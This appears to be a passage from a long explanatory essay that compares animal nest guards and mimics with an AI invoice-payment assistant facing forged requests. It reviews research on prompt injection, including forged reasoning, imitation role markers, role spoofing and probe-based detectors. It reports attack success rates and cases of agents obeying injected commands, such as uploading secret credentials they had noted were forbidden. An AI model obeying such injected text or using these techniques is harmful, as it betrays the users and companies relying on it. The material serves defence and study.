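Animals that guard a nest face the same decision, and the biologist H. Kern Reeve modelled it in 1989. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, including Reeve, 2020) describes the theory and reviews 30 years of research on it. A honeybee guard compares the smell of each arriving bee with that of its own colony. Nestmates usually match better than strangers, but the two groups overlap, so any cut-off lets in some strangers or turns away some nestmates. Reeve's optimal cut-off depends on how often the guard meets each kind of bee and on the consequences of accepting or rejecting each.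 These two factors correspond to the prior odds and the loss-to-value ratio. Reeve also modelled animals that search for a mate and stop at the first acceptable one, but a payment gate is closer to a guard because it keeps checking invoices after accepting one.

Guard bees adjust their cut-off for letting other bees into the hive. Downs and Ratnieks (2000), in *Adaptive shifts in honey bee (Apis mellifera L.) guarding behavior support predictions*, found that guards accepted 80% of nestmates and 25% of strangers while nectar was scarce and bees from other hives came to steal honey. When nectar became plentiful and robbing declined, the guards eventually let every bee in.

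Honeybee guards can quickly become stricter about which bees they admit. Couvillon, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *En garde*, put sugar syrup outside one hive, which sent its foragers out to investigate five neighbouring hives. Within 15 minutes, the guards at those hives had become stricter. Over the whole experiment, they accepted 30% of strangers instead of 59%, but also only 52% of nestmates instead of 74%. They were no stricter with strangers from the foragers' hive than with strangers from another hive.

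Fraud also comes in waves, so a prior averaged over a year will far overstate the share of honest requests in the week of a campaign. In the last row of the table, a tenfold rise in malicious requests is enough to stop payment, even though fraudsters are no better at forging the cue. A gate that counts confirmed forgeries can require more proof when the count jumps, as the guards did, but its owner should expect it to hold more honest invoices too.

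Of the 361 papers that Scharf and colleagues examined, 45 drew hypotheses directly from Reeve's models. About 80% of these found what the models predicted and 9% found the opposite. Most of the 45 concerned the simplest guard model, so the results are good evidence that guards adjust in the right direction but weak evidence for the finer predictions. In one of the failures, the models predicted that paper wasps would become stricter after a parasitic species took over their nests, but the wasps made more errors of both kinds, possibly because the parasite interferes with recognition. The threshold rule does not account for such interference, so it does not cover prompt injection of the gate itself.

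For a predator, the wrong action is biting something poisonous. *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* (Kikuchi and Pfennig, 2013) explains how biologists apply signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise, to this choice. A predator should attack prey only if attacking animals that look like it benefits the predator on average. So even a poor mimic should be safe if the poisonous species it resembles is common or especially dangerous.

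Kikuchi and Pfennig (2009), in *High-model abundance may permit the gradual evolution of Batesian mimicry*, tested the effect of abundance with 780 clay snakes. Some were drab, some had the full pattern of a harmless species that mimics the venomous coral snake, and some were halfway between. Predators attacked the halfway snakes more than the others in North Carolina, where coral snakes are rare, but not in Florida, where they are common. The North Carolina difference was based on 49 attacks and was only just statistically significant. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested the effect of danger using people, who received either an electric shock or a harmless vibration when they "attacked" the wrong image. The results also fitted the theory. The same logic applies to an AI system that must refuse whenever a request might be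 dangerous, so a cruder imitation will make it refuse when the danger is worse.

### When a forgery pays

The share of attackers who can show a cue is partly their own choice. If an attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and then brings in $G$, a forger who wants money should make it when

$$sG > C,$$

where $C$ is the forging cost. This is the impostor's half of the separating condition, with the gain discounted for attempts that fail. A 1% chance of $88,000 is worth $880, so a cue that costs more than that to forge should deter anyone who is in it for profit. (It may not deter a spy or a vandal.) Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that $C$ has to include finding a suitable victim and turning access into money, which are often harder than the break-in.

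Many costs do not recur with each victim. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its total cost. Suppose it costs $F$ to develop a forgery and $c$ to use it on each target. Against $N$ targets, it pays when

$$sG > \frac{F}{N} + c.$$

A forger might spend $50,000 finding a wording that makes a certain model pay invoices. Sending it costs 10 cents per company, and 2% of attempts get a $1,500 invoice paid, so each attempt brings in $30 on average. The forger would lose money targeting one company, but breaks even at about 1,700. At 10,000 companies, the cost falls to $5.10 per company and the profit is $249,000. The portal break-in costs $2,000 for each supplier, so at $1,500 an invoice the forger loses money however many suppliers they try.

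The development cost protects a gate only while few other gates share its weakness. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) observes that a dog's name used as a password may open the occasional bank account, but learning a million users' dogs' names would cost far more than the names are worth. Language models have weakened this protection, since a program can now look up a target and write a personal message. Attackers who still work by hand have to choose rich victims. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, they also need that wealth to be visible, which may be why fraudsters address large invoices to financial controllers.

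Copies of a language model are ideal targets for a scalable attack. Thousands of companies may run the same model, and an attacker can often buy access to it and test a forgery in private before sending it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked on 9 models and produced 21 of the 41 behaviours participants were trying to cause. The participants may have started from a shared template, but that would also be a kind of reuse. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), most attacks suited only one model and one behaviour. A minority carried over with small changes, and one injection caused violations in 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, both now old models.

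Most animal mimics cannot spread this way, because each one has to grow its own disguise. The disguise also protects less well as mimics become more common, an effect that *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* calls negative frequency dependence. An attacker can send a digital forgery to every company within an hour, before anyone has learned from the first loss. Copies of a model do not exchange information about attacks, so the developer has to notice the attack and change the model, or each company has to change its gate.

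This also affects how to read the 1% in the table. It might mean that one attacker in a hundred can forge the cue at any given time, or that nobody can for 99 days and everybody can on the hundredth. The long-run average is the same, but in the second case the losses all come at once, at every company that relies on the cue.

### Combining cues

A second cue adds proof only if some attackers who can forge the first cannot forge the second. Suppose 95% of honest senders show each cue and 1% of attackers can forge each. If the cues are independent within each group, their likelihood ratios multiply to $95 \times 95 = 9{,}025$. But if every attacker who can forge the first can also forge the second, about 90% of honest senders still show both and so do 1% of attackers, which gives a ratio of 90. This is slightly worse than the 95 from one cue alone, because the second cue rejects some honest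 senders and no additional attackers.

A familiar display name, a correct job title and a convincing style all come from whoever writes the email, so they count roughly as one cue. Less obviously, a message from the supplier's real mailbox and a confirmation through the supplier's portal may also be linked, because a thief who controls the mailbox may be able to use it to reset the portal password. The designer should ask what an attacker could do after defeating each check, and look for a second check that would still work.

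Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a formula for the benefit of independent layers. If each of $n$ layers fails with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent attacks gets through them all is

$$1 - (1 - p^n)^N.$$

If ten layers each failed 43% of the time, independently of one another, at least one of five attacks would get through all ten about 0.1% of the time. If the layers always failed together, they would protect no better than a single layer, and at least one of the five attacks would get through 94% of the time.

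Even independent layers lose most of their value if an attacker can beat them one at a time. Lohn also models an attacker for whom each layer, once broken, stays broken. This attacker needs about 13 failed attempts on average to get past the same ten layers, whereas one who has to beat all ten at once would need about 4,600 attempts. A gate that returns the message "the account number was accepted but the reference was wrong" helps the attacker beat the layers one at a time. Telling the sender only that the invoice is on hold reveals much less.

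Several language models voting on a request may also provide fewer independent layers than their number suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges (five small models with two prompts each) choose the better of two answers. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which made their ten votes equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. By the same measure, their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

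Using judges from different providers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But among the strongest judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from the same provider. Adding weaker models to the strong ones provided more independent evidence, but the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strong models alone, so more independence does not always improve accuracy. Nobody was attacking these judges, and an attacker would look specifically for the errors they share.

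### Making a wrong action cheaper

When better proof is unavailable, the designer can lower $L$ instead. If the assistant may pay at most $500 without a clerk, the loss-to-value ratio falls from 20,000 to about 114, and the odds of 949 to 1 are good enough even though every attacker can show the cue. The limit has to apply to total payments, or a forger will split one large invoice into 176 small ones. The company should also keep monitoring the share of forgeries, because a check that anyone can pass will attract more of them. Once about 1 request in 120 is malicious, paying is no longer worthwhile even at $500.

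A limit also reduces what the forger can gain. In the example with 10,000 companies, capping payments at $200 would cut the value of each attempt from $30 to $4, which is less than the $5.10 each attempt costs. The forger would then need about 13,000 companies to break even.

Reversible actions work in a similar way. Herley notes that banks can undo most transfers once somebody discovers the fraud, so thieves with stolen passwords need "money mules", who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible method. The supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. Invoice payments may be harder to reverse, since a bank may be less willing to undo a payment that the company itself ordered.

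Delaying a payment keeps it reversible, but this only helps if somebody checks it during the delay. In Lohn's model of delay, a defender who discovers attacks at a constant rate $\lambda$ misses a share $e^{-\lambda t}$ of them after a time $t$. If discovery takes two days on average, holding a payment for one day still misses 61% of forgeries, while holding it for a week misses 3%. The week's delay cuts the expected loss on an $88,000 forgery to about $2,700 and brings the ratio to about 600, so the forgeable cue would be enough again. But if nobody checks held invoices until the real supplier complains, $\lambda$ is close to zero and holding the payment for a week achieves almost nothing. Delay can also lower $V$, for example when a supplier offers a discount for prompt payment. The fraudsters made delay look expensive by putting an expiring 10% discount on their invoices.

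Another option is to begin with a small step and see what happens, as birds do with doubtful prey. For *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022) put out 4,800 mealworms in parks in China and Japan, some of them injected with bitter quinine. They varied the proportion of harmless worms within the groups that shared a warning colour. Birds most often tasted a worm and then rejected it when 40% or 60% were harmless, which is when the colour was the poorest guide to whether a worm was bitter. But as a share of all the worms attacked, these rejections followed the expected pattern only in Japan.

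A company can copy the birds by sending $1 to a supplier's new bank account before sending $88,000. This limits the first loss, but the payment alone doesn't show who owns the account. A bird can learn from a taste whether a worm is harmless, because harmless worms are not bitter, but a $1 payment arrives in a fraudster's account just as it would in a supplier's, and the fraudster will confirm by email that it arrived. The test is informative only if the company checks with the supplier in a way that the fraudster cannot answer, such as by calling a telephone number it already had on file.

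## Writing style and role labels as cues

Telephoning every supplier takes time, so a designer would like the model to reject forged orders by itself. The invoice assistant must then recognise when an order came from an email and not from the finance manager. The application's role label identifies the source, but the text also contains hints, such as a manager's brisk tone. An attacker can write the hints but not the label, so a safe model would follow the label whenever the two conflict. Experiments published in 2026 show that models often follow the hints instead.

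### Forged reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning has its own role, and the model generally acts on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues tested whether an outsider could supply some of the reasoning. They had a second language model write a short passage in the target model's reasoning style, concluding that a harmful request was allowed, and attached the passage to the request. They sent both in a single message with the correct user label and did not refine the attack after seeing the answers.

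The 313 requests came from StrongREJECT, a standard collection of harmful questions. Six OpenAI models from 2025 complied with 0–4% of them when asked directly or with standard jailbreaks (known tricks for getting past refusals). With the forged reasoning attached, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17–52%, while o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models complied with more than 80%. Three models from other developers complied with 74–92%.

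A second experiment used an agent that could run commands on a computer. The user asked it to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a file of secret credentials. Across 100 pages, the instruction alone worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning to the page raised the rate to 56–70%. In one published transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent noted that uploading secrets was forbidden, then uploaded them.

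To test whether the forged reasoning worked because it was persuasive, Ye and colleagues varied its argument and style separately. When they replaced the justifications with absurd ones, such as that the request was allowed because the user was wearing a green shirt, the attack worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When they kept the original argument but had a model reword it in ordinary prose, success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing only the phrase "The user", which often begins the model's reasoning, cut success to 42%. Turning the clipped, note-like sentences into standard prose cut it to 26%.

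A style like this is very easy to forge. With a few samples of the target's reasoning, an attacker can produce the passage in one call to a language model. Some companies hide their models' reasoning, but Ye and colleagues got samples by getting the models to include some of it in their visible answers. Several families of models reason in such similar styles that one set of samples worked for most of them.

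### Role probes

A model that follows a forged passage may do so because it misidentifies the writer, or it may identify the writer correctly and follow the passage anyway. To tell these apart, Ye and colleagues examined the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers a model computes for each token. A *role probe* is a simple classifier that estimates a token's role from its hidden state.

Ye and colleagues trained the classifier on 250 passages of web text, each placed under five role labels. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on the hidden states. Ordinary conversations would not work as training data, because text with a user label nearly always sounds like a user too, and the classifier could learn either the label or the style.

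They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning correctly scored 85% on average as reasoning, and still scored 83% when they removed every label. When they labelled the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. They repeated the test on four open-weight models, this time labelling text in a user's style as tool output, the label an injected command would have. That text still scored 76–88% as user text.

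The classifiers had learned only the effect of labels, yet they responded to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models represent "labelled as a user" and "sounds like a user" in much the same way, and that style outweighs the label when the two conflict. They call this *role confusion*, where untrusted text that imitates a role gains that role's authority. The forged reasoning in the StrongREJECT attacks scored 79% as reasoning, while the model's real reasoning scored 68%. The forged text scored 29% after it was reworded.

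If role confusion causes injections to succeed, injections that confuse the model more should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues put one fixed command into web pages in 212 different wrappers. Some wrappers stated that the command came from the user, some copied the message format of another model, and some did not indicate a role. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group where it scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time in the group where it scored highest. The score predicted success even among wrappers that gave the command the same role label.

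This is good evidence that confusion matters, since the command never changed. But it comes from one fairly small model, and a wrapper might raise the score and, for some other reason, also make the command more persuasive. Probes need access to hidden states, so the evidence for closed commercial models is only behavioural.

### Position and written headings

Like style, position is an easily faked cue. gpt-oss-20b recognised system messages largely by where they usually appear. When Ye and colleagues placed a correctly labelled system message 100 tokens into the text, it scored only about 5% as system text, while unlabelled text at the very beginning scored close to 100%.

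Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, had already seen a model learn this shortcut. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, to follow the system message and treat everything from the user as data. It first learned to recognise instructions by the type of task, and its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the two roles. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this. The model then resisted one kind of attack every time, but less than half the time when the researchers put a few harmless sentences, such as a remark that it was an AI assistant, before the main instruction. More training examples reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues expect each such repair to leave another shortcut.

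They also showed how training against attacks can teach a model to react to a phrase wherever it appears. They trained GPT-3.5 on examples of the instruction hierarchy, then told it to ignore its constraints. It refused 99.8% of the time when this came from the user, as it should have, but also 99.2% of the time when the same words came in the system message, which had the authority to lift the constraints. Before the training, it had refused the user 100% of the time and the system message 74% of the time. So the training had made the model worse at telling the two speakers apart, and a test containing only attacks would not have shown this.

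Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these cues by giving 14 open-weight models identical instructions in different positions and roles. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models that followed either one chose the first 72–95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, the later one usually won. For tasks such as choosing which tool to call, they also compared a policy in the real system message with the same policy in a user message, under a heading that attributed it to the operator. Anyone who can write to the model can type such a heading, yet the real system message won less often in all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

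### Imitation markers

Applications separate roles with a *chat template*, a fixed pattern of markers around each message. The most important markers are usually *special tokens*, single entries reserved in the model's vocabulary. The tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, should produce one only where the application starts or ends a message. If somebody types a special token's characters into an email, the tokenizer should split them into several ordinary tokens. If the tokenizer does this, a special token is close to an index signal, because only the serving software can produce it.

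Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, tested attacks in which the attacker types imitation role markers so that a tool result appears to contain a system message followed by a user's request. They used two benchmarks of agents with simulated tools, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The average attack success rate, the share of attempts that got the agent to do what the attacker wanted, rose from 5% to 32% on AgentDojo and from 15% to 46% on InjecAgent. Using the markers to fake a whole conversation in which the assistant gradually agreed to the request raised the InjecAgent rate to 52%.

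The attacker does not need to know the target's exact template. OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's template secret, but imitating the one from its open-weight gpt-oss models raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6% to 40%. Filters that delete known markers did not solve the problem, since the attack still succeeded more often than a plain injection after Chang and colleagues randomly altered a tenth of the template's characters. Reminding the model of the user's instructions did not solve it either. Separate injection detectors reduced successful attacks, but they discarded so many tool results that the agents often failed at their real tasks.

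These attacks could work because the markers look right or because the tokenizer turns them into real special tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, tested this by sending models the same text with the markers encoded either as special tokens or as ordinary ones. Using ordinary tokens reduced attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 98% to 40%, and by 39 to 66 percentage points across three of the four model families. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, attack success fell by at most 8 points, apparently because the model inferred the fake roles from the text while reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it fell by about 50 points.

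A company that runs its own model should therefore check its tokenizer settings. Zhan and colleagues note that vLLM, a common program for serving models, converts typed markers in tool results into real special tokens. The software company Hugging Face offers a setting that prevents this, but only for tokens that the model's configuration declares as special. The 400 most downloaded chat models on its site had 67 distinct configurations, and 33 of these did not declare the markers that surround tool output, so an outsider could still forge those markers even with the setting on.

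Even correct settings protect mainly against attackers who use the standard markers. When Zhan and colleagues searched through more than a hundred alternative spellings for each model, the best ones came within 2 to 12 points of the attack success rate without the defence. The most effective replacements were often ordinary tokens whose internal representations were close to the special token's.

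### Role spoofing in commercial models

*Role spoofing* means making text from one role pass as text from a more trusted role. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that combines imitation role markers with text that sounds like a user. The tool result appears to end, the assistant appears to answer, and the user appears to ask for something else. The models received the imitation markers as ordinary tokens, so the attack would not have worked on a model that relied only on special tokens to identify roles.

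The experiment measured how often models mistake the speaker, separately from whether they agree to do harm. AgentDojo includes openly malicious tasks that a model may refuse whoever asks. Each model's score is therefore the success rate of the attacker's task when it is injected, divided by its success rate when the real user requests it. A score of 100% means that the model obeyed the fake user as often as the real one. The table gives the results for AgentDojo's office tasks, based on more than 100 random pairings of a user's task with an attacker's.

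| Model | Ratio | Injected request carried out | Genuine request carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Claude Opus 5's ratio is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error, so the model probably does not prefer fake users to real ones.

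Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler test from 24 tasks, any of which could be either the user's or the attacker's. For instance, the user might ask the agent to read an email and add a meeting to the calendar, while text in the email asks it to forward a message. No company would want an outsider to request some of these tasks, such as wiring an invoice total to an external account. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. That model's ratio of 96.3% on AgentDojo suggests that it isn't generally resistant.

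Models can track roles by *content*, inferring the role from the style and meaning of the text, or by *structure*, using the markers and role names around it. Edelman and colleagues tested these separately by showing a model a conversation and asking whether a short quotation came from a tool. In one version, a message contained text typical of another role but no imitation role markers. In the other, the messages were random web text, which gives no clue to the speaker, with imitation markers inserted. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever misled by the content but failed on the imitation markers, while GPT-5.4 was misled more often by the content.

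This complicates Ye and colleagues' conclusion that style dominates. Style may dominate in the open-weight models they probed, but some commercial models apparently rely more on structure. The results also depend on how the researchers phrase the question, so they are better evidence that models differ than of exactly how much any one model relies on each cue. An attacker can imitate both cues and so does not need to know which one a model relies on more.

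### Why models do not rely on the special token

In principle, a model can easily recognise roles from special tokens. It only needs to find the latest special token that opens a message and read the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do this.

Their proof also shows why training might not produce this behaviour. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to score earlier positions in the text, and it takes information mostly from those with the highest scores. Leaving out the content-based part, the score of position $j$ is roughly

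$$S_j = \kappa j + \beta\,(n_j + s_j + \eta f_j).$$

Here $n_j$ is 1 if the token is a role name, $s_j$ is 1 if it follows a real special token, and $f_j$ is 1 if it follows an imitation. Each is 0 otherwise. The term $\kappa j$ slightly favours later positions, and $\beta$ is large enough to outweigh it. The value of $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much an imitation counts.

Suppose $\kappa = 1$ and $\beta = 1{,}000$. A tool message has its real role name at position 40, and an attacker has placed the word "user" at position 90, after an imitation marker. With $\eta = 0$, the real role name scores 2,040 and the fake one 1,090, so the model correctly identifies the message as a tool message. With $\eta = 1$, the fake one scores 2,090, so the model mistakes the message for a user message.

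If the training conversations contain no imitation markers, $f_j$ is always 0 and $\eta$ has no effect on the model's answers. Training adjusts a model only according to its answers, so training on these conversations cannot favour $\eta = 0$. Similarly, if all text with a user label sounds like a user, a model that relies on style still gets the right answer. Earlier training on web text may even favour the wrong rule, because transcripts there mark their speakers with ordinary characters.

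To see which rules training produces, Edelman and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on artificial conversations in which each role used its own mixture of words. In the first phase, most of the text had no role markers and some had informal ones. The second marked roles with special tokens. By the end of the second phase, the model handled normal conversations almost perfectly and resisted imitation markers on their own, but user-like words in a tool message fooled it. The third phase taught it to resist such words, but the imitation markers it had previously resisted now fooled it. Its attention had moved from the content to the role names, whether real or fake. An attack that imitated both content and markers still worked, though slightly less well than before.

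They found a similar gap in Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized open-weight model. They fine-tuned one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers, then tested both on attacks that had not appeared in training. The table shows how often each copy correctly answered questions about who sent a message.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
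|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training against both attacks together might work better, and Edelman and colleagues accept that it may eventually stop this form of role spoofing. But they worry that the model could still learn another unreliable rule that happens to fit the new examples.

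A fish that attacks an anglerfish's lure makes the same kind of mistake, relying on a wriggle that usually means food. But the fish cannot see what is behind the lure before it attacks, whereas the model receives the genuine special token along with the imitation. Models do learn to use the genuine token, but they don't learn to trust it alone. In all three pairs of models that Zhan and colleagues compared, training a model to follow instructions strengthened its response to the genuine token.

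### Why vendors can report low injection rates

Ratios can be close to 100% even though AI companies' own tests often find that few injections succeed, partly because the ratio leaves out a model's other reasons for refusing. Claude Opus 5 could hardly tell the fake user from the real one, but it carried out fewer than a third of the injected tasks because it refused or failed most of them regardless of who asked. This gives some protection against an instruction to steal a security code, but much less against an instruction to pay an invoice, because the assistant is meant to pay invoices.

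The threat model (the assumptions about what the attacker can do) is also permissive, because Edelman and colleagues let the attacker put any characters into a tool result. AgentDojo normally converts results to YAML, a text format that *escapes* certain characters, rewriting them so that they lose their special function. With YAML, the attack did not work on Claude Opus 5 but still achieved a ratio of 86.6% on GPT-5.4. When Edelman and colleagues switched to JSON, another common format, with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. A company that tested Claude Opus 5 only with YAML would therefore miss its vulnerability to the attack with JSON.

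The attacker also needs some knowledge of the conversation. The AgentDojo injections imitated both the tool call and the answer the assistant would have given to a genuine tool result. This is difficult if the user could be asking about anything, but someone who sends a fake invoice to an accounts inbox can guess quite well what the assistant has been told to do. So the low success rates that vendors report for a broad set of attacks may not apply to an agent with one predictable job.

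### Comparing the model's belief with the true role

The serving software always has a record of the role it gave each message. If it could also read what Edelman and colleagues call the model's "belief" about the role, it could flag any message where the two differ.

The first detection method was to ask the model who had sent each passage. It detected every injection in the test on both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, because the models attributed part of the tool result to somebody else. But when the injection included an instruction to attribute everything to a tool, the method detected none of the injections on Gemma and 25% on Qwen, because the attacker could influence the answer through the same text that had caused the confusion.

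Edelman and colleagues then used role probes, which read the hidden states directly. They trained the probes on conversations with real special tokens and random words, so the probes could not rely on style. The probes learned to separate tool output from everything else. For each tool result, the detector takes the highest score of any token, so an attacker cannot hide a command by surrounding it with harmless text. Ye and colleagues had trained their probes on single messages, and Edelman and colleagues attribute the improvement to using whole conversations.

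The detector caught more than 99% of injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. It also caught every injection that told the model to lie about its source. It outperformed probes trained directly on injections and the best of more than 100 probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues. It raised no false alarms in about 2,200 clean conversations, although the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 700.

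A company needs access to a model's hidden states to run such a detector, so customers of a closed model depend on its provider. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic uses linear probes, the same simple type of classifier, to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5. Edelman and colleagues tested their detector on two open-weight models. The injections were new to the probes, but nobody had optimised them to evade detection. An attacker with a copy of the model might search for text that confuses the model without raising the detector's score. Some legitimate tool results could also trigger false alarms. An archive of customer chats, for example, is full of text that users really wrote, so a company with such records should check how often the detector flags them.

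The detector also does not catch lies that involve no role confusion. If a fraudulent invoice gives a new bank account but isn't written to sound like the manager, the model can correctly recognise it as tool output and still pay it. Such invoices would pass the detector as easily as honest ones, so its likelihood ratio for them is 1.

### Changing the architecture

Developers can build the role into each token instead of watching for confusion. A model converts every token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a token normally gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. *Role embeddings* add a different set of numbers for each role. The application chooses which set to add, so nothing typed in an email can change it.

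In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that one such scheme, which learns role embeddings during training, gave little or no more protection against injections in outside text than ordinary training with marked sections. Their alternative rotates the embedding of every data token by a fixed amount and leaves instruction embeddings unchanged. They applied this to models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them without examples of attacks. The average success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

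Wang and colleagues changed the numbers that mark each token's position, leaving a large gap between the system message and the user's text. This made it easier for the model to tell the two apart. In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each role a separate stream of tokens. The model reads and writes several streams at once, with an extra embedding to identify each one. Su, Yang and colleagues report that this makes the model more robust to prompt injection.

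Edelman and colleagues point out that the research on role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams did not test imitation special tokens. Those tests matter because a model can already get the right answer from writing style in ordinary training data, so it can ignore a role embedding just as it ignores a special token.

All these designs also require the application to identify the role of each piece of text in advance. Zverev and colleagues explicitly assume that it can. This assumption is reasonable for an email that a tool fetches, but not for text that a user pastes into the chat.

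## Secrets, signatures and the channel a message came through

Correct role labels do not protect the invoice assistant if the model treats a supplier's words as the manager's. A designer can instead require something that nobody can produce just by writing an email, such as a password, a signature made with a secret key, or a record that the company's own software keeps. A password is the weakest of these because anyone who learns it can use it.

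### Fairy-wren passwords

Superb fairy-wrens, small Australian songbirds, use a kind of password to recognise their chicks. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo lays its eggs in their nests, and the cuckoo chick throws out the wrens' young. The nest is domed and dark, so the parents cannot easily see what they are feeding. *Embryonic learning of vocal passwords in superb fairy-wrens reveals intruder cuckoo nestlings* (Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues, 2012) reports that mothers call to their eggs and that the chicks later beg for food with key elements of that call.

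*Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* (Yong, 2012) reports that researchers recorded 15 nests continuously. The mother's call is a two-second trill with 19 elements. She repeats it about every four minutes while sitting on the eggs, from the ninth day of incubation until they hatch about a week later. The chicks copy a single note, which varies a lot between broods.

To find out whether chicks inherit the note or learn it, the researchers swapped eggs between nests. The chicks' calls were more like their foster mothers' than their genetic mothers', and cuckoo chicks' calls were least like the mothers'. The researchers also played recorded begging calls to adults, which responded more to calls from chicks hatched in their own nest than to calls from other wrens' chicks or cuckoos.

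The mother wren does not hide the password, so a cuckoo embryo in the nest hears it too, but for less time. Cuckoos usually lay when the wren's eggs are about 12 days old. The University of Pennsylvania's *Forging a New Link* dates the first calls to day 10 instead of day 9, and gives the wren embryos five days to learn the call and the cuckoo two. The researchers think two days may be too few, so a cuckoo might pass if its egg were laid earlier or if it learned faster.

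Many cuckoos survive the check anyway. Yong cites earlier work by Naomi Langmore in which wrens abandoned only 40% of the nests that held nothing but a bronze-cuckoo chick. The chicks can also adapt their begging calls to a new host. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes bronze-cuckoo chicks that researchers moved to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills. Over the nestling period, their calls became very similar to those of young thornbills.

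### Secret delimiters in a prompt

Some defences against prompt injection use secret delimiters, which mark where a piece of text begins and ends. The application puts the supplier's email between two delimiters and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. If the sender knows the closing delimiter, they can type it halfway through the email and make the rest look like part of the application's instructions.

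One remedy is to use delimiters that attackers cannot type. *StruQ* (2024) used reserved tokens, like the special tokens in chat templates, and found that they gave strong security without making the model less useful. Another remedy is to make delimiters unpredictable. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) improves on a scheme that picks delimiters at random from a fixed pool. Because that pool is in a public code repository, an attacker can prepare for every delimiter in it. The improved version generates a new delimiter for each request, to stop an attacker from getting the model to reveal one in a reply and then reusing it.

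Guessing is easy to prevent. Eight random letters allow about 209 billion combinations, and the application can choose them after the email has arrived and check that the email does not contain them. But the model still has to do the checking, and unlike ordinary code, it does not compare strings exactly. An attacker may succeed with a delimiter that only looks official, as Zhan and colleagues found with alternative spellings of role markers. *FATH* (2024), which presents a defence based on authentication tags, includes a test of this kind, in which attackers invent their own tags to confuse the boundaries.

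A password that the model checks has the same problem. Suppose the system message allows the invoice assistant to change a supplier's bank details only if the request contains a certain password. The password is in the same stream as the supplier's email, so an attacker can use the email to instruct the model to repeat the password, or to claim that the company has changed it. Ordinary code should check the password before the model sees the request, and the password should never enter the stream.

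Even then, a supplier that emails a password reveals it to anyone who can read that email. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* does not claim that its delimiters provide cryptographic authentication, and recommends adding HMAC-SHA256, a standard method of proving knowledge of a secret without sending it, for real use.

### Authentication codes and signatures

HMAC-SHA256 produces a *message authentication code*, a short tag that depends on both a message and a secret key. A supplier could use one for its invoices as follows:

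1. The supplier and the company agree on a secret key $k$, using some channel other than email.
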